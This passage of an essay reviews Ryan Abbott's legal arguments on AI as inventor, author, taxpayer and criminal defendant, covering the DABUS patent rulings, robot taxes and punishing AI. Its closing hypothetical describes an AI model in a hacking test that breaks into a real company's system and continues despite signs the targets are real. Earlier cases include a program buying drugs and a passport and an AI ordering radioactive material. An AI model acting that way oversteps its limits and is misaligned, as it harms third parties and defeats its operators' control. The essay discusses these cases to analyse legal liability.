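The UK Supreme Court said that nobody had investigated Thaler's claim that DABUS made the inventions on its own. The patent office had to take the claim as true, and the courts decided the case on the same assumption. Kitchin remarked that the outcome "might well have been different" if Thaler had claimed to be an inventor who used DABUS as a sophisticated tool. The US appeals court did not test the claim either, and ruled on the meaning of "individual" in the patent statute.

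Beach accepted Thaler's description of DABUS "for present purposes", but considered the system only semi-autonomous. According to that description, people first trained DABUS on basic concepts and then approved or rejected the ideas it offered. Later it ran freely and strengthened ideas linked to "hot buttons", which were predetermined outcomes such as pleasure. The description does not show how far those human choices led to the container. The appeal judges of the Federal Court of Australia said that whether the application had a human inventor "remains undecided", and thought Thaler's ownership and running of DABUS might be relevant.

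Germany's Federal Court of Justice came closest to rejecting the factual claim. It reasoned that no system then known searched for inventions without any human preparation or influence. It let Thaler name himself as inventor and state that he had prompted DABUS to produce the invention. The Swiss court reached a similar result, reasoning that a person who recognises an AI's output as an invention and applies for a patent on it counts as the inventor.

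DABUS is therefore weak evidence that machines can invent, but the same legal problem will arise with any research system that does an inventor's work.

### Naming a human instead

The German and Swiss rulings avoid the loss of protection that troubled Beach, but only by widening the idea of a human inventor. Abbott had objected to this solution in 2016, in a passage that Beach quoted. Suppose someone gives an AI public battery schematics and asks for a phone battery that lasts twice as long, and the AI returns a complete design. If recognising the design is enough to make someone the inventor, the first person to notice it qualifies, even an intern or a visitor.

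US policy is stricter, at least as written. In February 2024 the patent office told its examiners to apply the *Pannu* factors, a test from a 1998 case about joint inventors, to people who had worked with AI. Singh, Sareen and Joshi explain in *Mapping the global borderlines of AI-assisted inventions* that a joint inventor must contribute significantly to conceiving the invention or putting it into practice, and that the contribution must also be significant relative to the whole invention.

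The office withdrew this guidance in November 2025. It now uses the *Pannu* factors only when several people claim to have invented something together. When one person works with AI, the office asks whether that person conceived the invention, which means having a definite and permanent idea of the complete, working invention. It treats the AI as a tool, like laboratory equipment.

The person who asked for the better battery probably fails this test. But examiners normally accept the names on an application, so the applicant may still get the patent, and the truth may come out only if a competitor challenges the patent in court. An honest applicant who says that the AI did everything gets no patent. This supports Abbott's warning about false claims. In September 2026, Singh and colleagues reported that the United States, the EU and India all still required a human inventor.

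Some people defend the rule as a way to reserve credit for humans. Abbott answers that it does the reverse. Taking credit for a machine's work is not unfair to the machine, but it diminishes the achievements of people who did invent something. Conklin rightly finds the case for naming the AI less clear than the case for granting the patent. Abbott's answer shows that a patent should not name a person who invented nothing, but not that it must name the AI. An application could state that there was no human inventor and explain why the applicant owns the invention. Abbott mentions that Israel does not require a named inventor, and he suggests treating the AI's owner, user or programmer as the inventor if the patent office won't accept a machine.

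### Copyright in what AI makes

UK copyright law has had a similar rule since 1988. If a computer generates a work that has no human author, the law treats whoever made the arrangements necessary to create it as the author. US law has no such rule. When Thaler tried to register an image called *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, naming another of his AI systems as its author, the US Copyright Office refused. He challenged the refusal in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*.

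A federal appeals court upheld the refusal in March 2025. It held that the Copyright Act requires a human author, partly because many of its provisions, such as a copyright term based on the author's lifetime, make little sense for a machine. Thaler also argued that he was the author because he had built and used the system, but the court did not consider this argument because he had not properly raised it with the Copyright Office. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 2 March 2026, which left the ruling in place without endorsing it. People can still claim copyright in works they create with AI's help.

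Abbott (2016) had already argued that the Copyright Office was wrong to require a human author. By contrast, Craig (2021), in *The AI-Copyright Challenge*, argues from the purposes of copyright that nobody should have copyright in AI-generated output. This argument rests on the theory in Craig and Kerr's *The Death of the AI Author* (2021) that authorship is a way for people to communicate and form relationships. On this view, a machine that produces a good song has not done what an author does.

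This objection is much weaker for patents. A battery lasts just as long whoever designed it, whereas people may value a song partly because another person wrote it for them to hear. Even Beach treated copyright differently, because it requires a human author and protects the author's moral rights. A legislature could therefore allow patents on AI-generated inventions but refuse copyright in AI-generated songs, if it thought the two laws served different purposes.

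### Raising the standard for obviousness

Abbott's other proposal would make patents harder to get. To decide whether an invention is obvious, an examiner asks whether it would be obvious to an imagined average worker in the field, who knows the existing technology but is not inventive. In *Everything Is Obvious*, Abbott argues that once real researchers routinely use AI, this worker should have it too. With AI's help, the worker could do things that once took inventive skill, such as modelling how a protein folds, and could draw on research from distant fields. Once inventive AI becomes the standard way to do research in a field, Abbott would have it replace the worker altogether. The law would then judge people by what a machine can do, as it would judge drivers under the reasonable robot standard.

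Suppose a company wants to patent a new battery chemical. At present, the examiner asks whether it would have been obvious to an ordinary battery chemist. Under Abbott's final standard, the examiner would ask whether it would have been obvious to the AI that battery companies commonly use. One test Abbott suggests is whether that AI could easily reproduce the invention. As the commonly used AI improved, it could reproduce more inventions, so fewer would qualify for a patent.

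Abbott expects some patents to survive because the inventor had an unusual insight, a better AI than everyone else or, most likely, private data. But he argues that every invention may eventually be obvious to commonly used AI, which would end patents in their present form. He presented this in 2019 as the logical extreme of his argument. Perritt (2026), an emeritus law professor at Chicago-Kent, treats it as a threat that generative AI already poses to the patent system.

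Abbott's two proposals can work together. Patents would reward AI-generated inventions while these are unusual, and stop rewarding them once they are routine. The difficulty is again the cost of turning an invention into a product. If any standard AI could find a certain drug, nobody could patent it, but somebody would still have to pay for the trials. They would need another incentive, such as the temporary protection that regulators already give to the trial data for new drugs.

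The standard would also be hard to apply. Courts often decide patent disputes years after the application, and by then the standard AI may have learned about the invention from the patent itself. A fair test would need the AI as it was on the filing date. Abbott would also require applicants to disclose when an AI did an inventor's work, so the patent office could tell when AI had become standard in a field. But honest disclosure would make patents harder to get for every company in the field, which gives companies a reason to understate what their AI did.

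### Who would hold the patents?

Another objection is that a few companies with the best AI would collect most of the patents. Beach dismissed a related fear, that machines would overwhelm the patent system with applications, because a legal person must make each application and would control any patent. But a company is a legal person, so this requirement would not stop one company from filing thousands of applications.

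Abbott accepts that patents have "significant anticompetitive costs" and that routine patenting of what average workers produce would harm society. His remedy is the higher standard for obviousness, which would deny patents on anything ordinary AI can easily produce. This would reduce the number of patents but might not spread them among more owners. Abbott expects the remaining patents to depend on better AI or private data, and large companies are likely to have the most of both.

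Abbott's rule on ownership, which by default gives the patent to the AI system's owner, could make the problem worse. Thaler owned, programmed and operated DABUS, so no court had to choose between the owner and the user. But many businesses now use AI that belongs to another company. If a small battery firm rents an AI system and it designs a better battery, the system's owner would get the patent. Abbott argues that this default would do most to encourage AI invention, and that the parties could agree otherwise by contract. But a small firm may have little power to negotiate. Giving the patent to the user by default would protect the firm better and be just as neutral between AI and people.

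## Tax and criminal law: where Abbott stops short of treating AI like a person

Abbott would have patent law recognize an AI as an inventor, but he is more cautious about tax and criminal law. An AI has no income to tax and, in his view, no interests that a punishment could harm. He considers treating AI as a taxpayer or a defendant, but in both cases he prefers to change the rules for people and companies.

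### What a worker and a machine cost

A US employer pays 6.2% of an employee's wages towards Social Security, the state pension system, and 1.45% towards Medicare, which provides health insurance for older people. Suppose a shop can hire an assistant for $50,000 a year or rent a chatbot that does the same work for $52,000. The 7.65% payroll tax adds $3,825, bringing the assistant's cost to $53,825. So the shop saves $1,825 by choosing the chatbot, although the assistant costs $2,000 less before tax. The shop can deduct either cost from its taxable profits, so corporate income tax doesn't change the result.

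Payroll tax does favor the chatbot, but it changes the employer's choice only when the two costs are close. A $45,000 chatbot would be cheaper than the human assistant even without the tax, and a $55,000 one would be more expensive even with it. The Social Security part of the tax stops at a wage ceiling, so the advantage to machines is proportionally smaller for the best-paid jobs. Some of the tax also funds the assistant's pension, which a machine doesn't need.

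The economists Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo used a broader measure in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020). They estimated that the United States taxed labour at an effective rate of 25.5% to 33.5%, but equipment and software at about 10% in the 2010s and about 5% after the 2017 tax cuts. In their model, taxing labour and capital at the best rates would raise employment by about 4%. Their findings are stronger evidence for Abbott than the payroll tax alone.

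### Does an early deduction favour the machine?

Abbott also argues that companies can deduct the cost of some machines early. In *Should Robots Pay Taxes?*, Abbott and Bogenschneider (2018) compare a robot that costs $100,000 and lasts seven years with an employee who earns a total of $100,000 over those years. The company might deduct $50,000 of the robot's cost in the first year, $30,000 in the second and $10,000 in the third, but it deducts the wages in equal amounts over the seven years. They count the earlier deductions as an advantage for the robot because a tax saving is worth more now than later.

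But the company also pays for the robot at the start and then waits for half of its deduction, whereas it deducts an employee's wages in the year it pays them. On this point, the robot gets worse tax treatment than the employee even under the accelerated schedule, and deducting the whole price at once would only make the treatment equal. Abbott and Bogenschneider reply that paying early costs many large companies little because they hold cash that earns little, but such companies also gain little by deducting early.

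A machine gains a real tax advantage when the company borrows to buy it and can deduct the interest. Suppose a machine costs $100,000, lasts one year and brings in $105,000, and the interest rate is 5%. Before tax, the investment only breaks even. With an immediate deduction at the 21% corporate rate, the company saves $21,000 in tax and needs to borrow only $79,000. A year later it has $82,950 left after tax, exactly enough to repay the loan with interest. If it can also deduct the $3,950 of interest, it comes out about $830 ahead. Wages usually require less borrowing, because the company pays them as the work is done. Many US states add to the machine's advantage by exempting business equipment from sales tax.

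In July 2025 the One Big Beautiful Bill Act permanently restored businesses' ability to deduct the full cost of most equipment and some software immediately. This roughly matches the tax treatment of wages when a company uses its own money, and is more generous than that when the company borrows and can deduct the interest. The change doesn't affect a shop that rents a chatbot by the month, because the shop deducts the rent as it pays it. For rented AI, Abbott's case therefore depends mainly on payroll tax.

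### Would automation empty the treasury?

Abbott also worries about revenue, noting that income and employment taxes bring in almost 90% of US federal tax revenue and that an AI pays neither. Abbott and Bogenschneider start from a 2017 McKinsey estimate that existing technology could automate work worth $2.7 trillion a year in US wages. They put the total tax rate on workers at 25% to 55%, which implies a loss of about $0.7 trillion to $1.5 trillion a year. That range is closer to an upper limit than a forecast, because it assumes that companies automate everything they can, that nobody who loses a job finds another, and that the extra profits yield no tax.

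Abbott remarks that most of the tax base would disappear if all work were automated tomorrow. Conklin objects that people would still have to design, deliver and maintain the machines, and that a programmer pays more tax than the cashier the program replaces. Conklin adds that tax revenue has risen for sixty years as technology advanced, and that US unemployment reached a fifty-year low in 2019.

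The historical record supports Conklin up to a point. Tax revenue would have risen anyway with prices and population, but it also has not shrunk as a share of the economy. The argument about programmers is weaker now that AI writes much of the code. Conklin also overstates Abbott's certainty. Abbott accepts in the book that fears of lasting unemployment may prove exaggerated, and that revenue could rise if displaced workers find better jobs.

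Neither forecast affects the case for neutrality, because payroll tax would push the shop towards the more expensive chatbot even if the assistant found a new job the next day. Conklin points out that employers have many other reasons to prefer machines, which don't take holidays, join unions or sue for wrongful dismissal. Some of these are real costs of employing people, and a neutral tax system would not compensate for them.

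### Tax the robot, or tax capital?

Abbott and Bogenschneider set out five options, each with its own difficulty.

| Option | Main difficulty |
|---|---|
| Reduce deductions for companies that automate heavily | The government must measure automation, and companies may invest abroad instead |
| Charge companies for layoffs that automation causes | Companies may dismiss people before the law takes effect |
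| Abolish the employer's payroll tax | Social Security would run out of money sooner |
| Charge an extra tax on companies whose profits are high compared with their wage bill | It also affects companies that never replaced anyone |
| Raise the corporate tax rate | It affects every company and makes early deductions more valuable |

In the book, Abbott prefers higher taxes on corporate profits and capital gains, so that the government can rely less on taxing labour. A special tax on AI would be complicated and would penalise companies that really are more productive with fewer staff. It would also have to define what it taxes, and Kisska-Schulze and Mock (2021), in *The Robotic Revolution*, oppose a robot tax partly because they think nobody can define "robot" well enough to tax it. A general tax on capital avoids having to decide which to tax among self-checkout tills, spreadsheets and chatbots,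 which all do work that clerks once did.

But a higher corporate tax rate would not, by itself, get the assistant hired. The shop would still deduct the full cost of either option, $53,825 for the assistant or $52,000 for the chatbot, so the chatbot would still be cheaper. The increase helps only if the government uses the money to cut payroll tax. Without the employer's share of that tax, the assistant would cost $50,000 and the shop would hire them. Abbott says that abolishing payroll taxes may be the better way to achieve neutrality, but this would remove about 35% of federal revenue. His preferred tax is best understood as a way to pay for the payroll tax cut.

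The usual objection is that capital moves to wherever taxes are lower. Abbott thinks this fear is exaggerated for a market as large as the United States. Abbott and Bogenschneider add that a tax deduction is worth nothing in a country without corporate tax, so companies have a reason to put their robots where taxes are high. This answers the objection well for machines, but multinational companies can still shift their profits to tax havens, as Abbott and Bogenschneider acknowledge.

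Governments have shown little interest in these proposals. The European Parliament rejected a robot tax in February 2017. South Korea announced a so-called robot tax that August, but it only reduced an existing tax break for companies that buy automation equipment. In a 2020 interview for JURIST's *A Review of “The Reasonable Robot”*, Abbott cited the popularity of the US politicians Andrew Yang and Elizabeth Warren as a sign of support for redistribution. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a robot tax on large companies in October 2025, but a law Congress had passed that July kept the corporate rate at 21%.

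### Crimes without a guilty person

In 2015, for an art exhibition in Switzerland, a program called Random Darknet Shopper received $100 in bitcoin a week to spend at an online market. It bought Ecstasy and a Hungarian passport, and Swiss police seized the program along with its purchases. *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (Abbott and Sarch, 2019) opens with this case. It is fairly easy to resolve legally because under US law, for example, a prosecutor could charge the people who supplied the money or hosted the exhibition.

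They are mainly interested in irreducible AI crime, which they call "Hard AI Crime". In these cases, an AI does something that would be criminal if a person did it, and nobody can trace the harm to a criminally liable person. They imagine an AI that buys class materials for university students. It unexpectedly learns to order radioactive material from reading online discussions of engineering projects, and students die. The programmers and the university had lawful aims and took reasonable care, so none of them has committed a crime.

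A harm can be irreducible for practical reasons, because too many people shaped the system over too long a time, or for legal reasons, because each person's carelessness was too slight to deserve punishment. Most AI crime can be reduced to a crime by a person. Someone who uses AI to empty other people's bank accounts is guilty of theft, and a developer who knowingly ignores a serious risk of death can be guilty of homicide if someone dies. People can also be criminally liable for some harm that nobody foresaw, as when a burglar startles a homeowner who then dies of a heart attack.

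### The case for punishing the AI

Punishing an AI would not deter other AI systems today, but it might deter their developers and owners. If a court could order the destruction of a profitable AI, the people who stood to lose money would take more care. By convicting an AI, a court would also publicly condemn what happened to the victims. Abbott and Sarch cite Christina Mulligan, who argues that people harmed by a robot may need revenge against the robot itself to feel satisfied.

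Some basic principles of criminal law weigh against this. Most crimes require a guilty mind, such as an intention to cause harm, and nearly all require a voluntary act. Punishment is also supposed to respond to culpable wrongdoing, and a machine that cannot weigh reasons does not seem culpable.

Companies don't have minds either, yet courts convict them. Courts usually do this by attributing an employee's guilty mind to the company if the employee was doing the company's work and acting partly for its benefit. This is little help with irreducible AI crime, where there is usually no guilty person whose state of mind a court could attribute to the AI.

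Abbott and Sarch find it more promising to treat culpability as showing too little regard for interests the law protects. If a company learns that its waste is seeping into a town's drinking water and changes nothing, it shows this disregard. A court could say the same of an AI that can take account of people's interests but acts as if they didn't matter. To decide whether a self-driving car intended to hit someone, the court could ask whether the car kept adjusting its path to make a collision more likely. Alternatively, a legislature could create offences for AI that need no guilty mind, and bypass the voluntary-act rule by giving AI a legal duty to avoid certain harms.

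Critics of corporate punishment say that a company's guilt can always be reduced to the guilt of individuals, and the same objection applies to punishing AI. Abbott and Sarch answer that always finding a guilty individual would mean criminalizing momentary inattention and other tiny mistakes, and letting police search for them. This is a good reason to accept that some harms have no human culprit, but it doesn't show that the law should hold the AI guilty instead.

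### Why Abbott prefers to regulate people

Abbott and Sarch conclude that punishing AI would be coherent, but that the drawbacks outweigh the benefits. AI would need some form of legal personality, even if it carried only duties. They fear that rights would follow, as they did for companies. The US Supreme Court protected companies' political spending in *Citizens United* (2010) and recognised a company's religious claim in *Hobby Lobby* (2014). Convicting machines that have no guilty mind could also make convictions mean less, which would weaken the condemnation that victims are supposed to value.

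The deterrence argument is also weak because punishing an AI deters only the people who stand to lose by it, and the law can hold those people liable without prosecuting the AI.

Instead, Abbott and Sarch suggest new offences for using AI maliciously or recklessly and for failing to design, test or monitor it responsibly. They would also make a "Responsible Person" answer for each AI. For a commercial product this would be the manufacturer or supplier, and otherwise the owner, the developer or the user, in that order. The Responsible Person, which could be a company, would commit a crime if it negligently or recklessly failed in its legal duties to supervise the AI. Abbott and Sarch have "serious reservations" about convicting someone who did nothing wrong.

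This scheme doesn't fully close the gap, because nobody is convicted unless the Responsible Person was negligent, in which case someone was guilty all along. But criminal law already accepts that nobody is convicted when a careful driver kills a pedestrian, so accepting the same for a careful developer is consistent with neutrality.

For harm caused by AI, Abbott and Sarch generally prefer civil liability to criminal liability because it suits the present scale of the problem, departs less from existing practice and has fewer drawbacks. The Responsible Person could pay for harm caused by carelessness, or even for harm without fault, though liability without fault would be hard to reconcile with Abbott's argument that strict liability discourages safer machines. Another possibility is a fund like the US scheme for vaccine injuries, which uses a tax on vaccines to compensate people without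 requiring proof of fault.

### Do people want to punish AI?

Compensation may not satisfy everyone. In *Till I can get my satisfaction*, Ungless, Horne and Ross (2025) review research on public attitudes and warn of a "satisfaction gap" between the punishment people expect and what the law delivers. They describe work by Gabriel Lima and colleagues, whose participants held AI moderately responsible for harm and wanted to punish it. But most were unwilling to give AI the assets or independence that the researchers considered necessary for punishment. They thought punishment could help reform an AI, but doubted that it would deter one or give it what it deserved.

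In an older experiment, people gave up some of their own reward to reduce the reward of a computer program that had divided money unfairly, though they later recognised that money meant nothing to the program. Ungless and colleagues conclude that the urge to punish may conflict with what people believe on reflection, and that there is too little research to say what would satisfy victims.

This is a good reason to consider victims' feelings when designing a remedy, but a weak reason to convict machines. Abbott and Sarch argue that popularity does not make a punishment just. It is also unclear whether victims would feel better after a court ordered someone to delete a program. A public hearing that established what went wrong, and who should have prevented it, might help them more.

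### A security test that reaches real systems

A hypothetical case shows how the irreducibility test might work. Suppose a company tests how well its AI model can break into computer systems. The model's instructions describe a simulation, but a misconfiguration has connected the model to the internet, and it breaks into another company's real system. It encounters signs that the system is real and continues anyway.

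The first step of the test is to consider whether the same act would be a crime if a person did it. US law makes it a crime to enter a computer system intentionally without permission. A human tester who honestly believed the targets were simulated would probably lack that intention. A tester who saw signs that the targets were real and carried on would have a much weaker defence. The model behaved like the tester who carried on, but a court would still have to decide whether an AI can be reckless in the legal sense.

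The other half of the test is whether anyone can trace the harm to a criminally liable person. The misconfiguration is an obvious human cause, but setting up a test badly is not normally a crime. If the people involved were merely careless, the break-in could count as irreducible for legal reasons, even though its cause is known. If someone knew that the test could reach real systems and went ahead anyway, a prosecutor might be able to charge that person.

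Either way, the company that supplies the model is easy to identify, so it would be the Responsible Person under Abbott and Sarch's default rule. The law could require the company to make sure, before a test begins, that the test is cut off from outside systems, and to compensate the owners of any system its model damages. Prosecuting the model would not make the next test safer unless someone also checked the connection.
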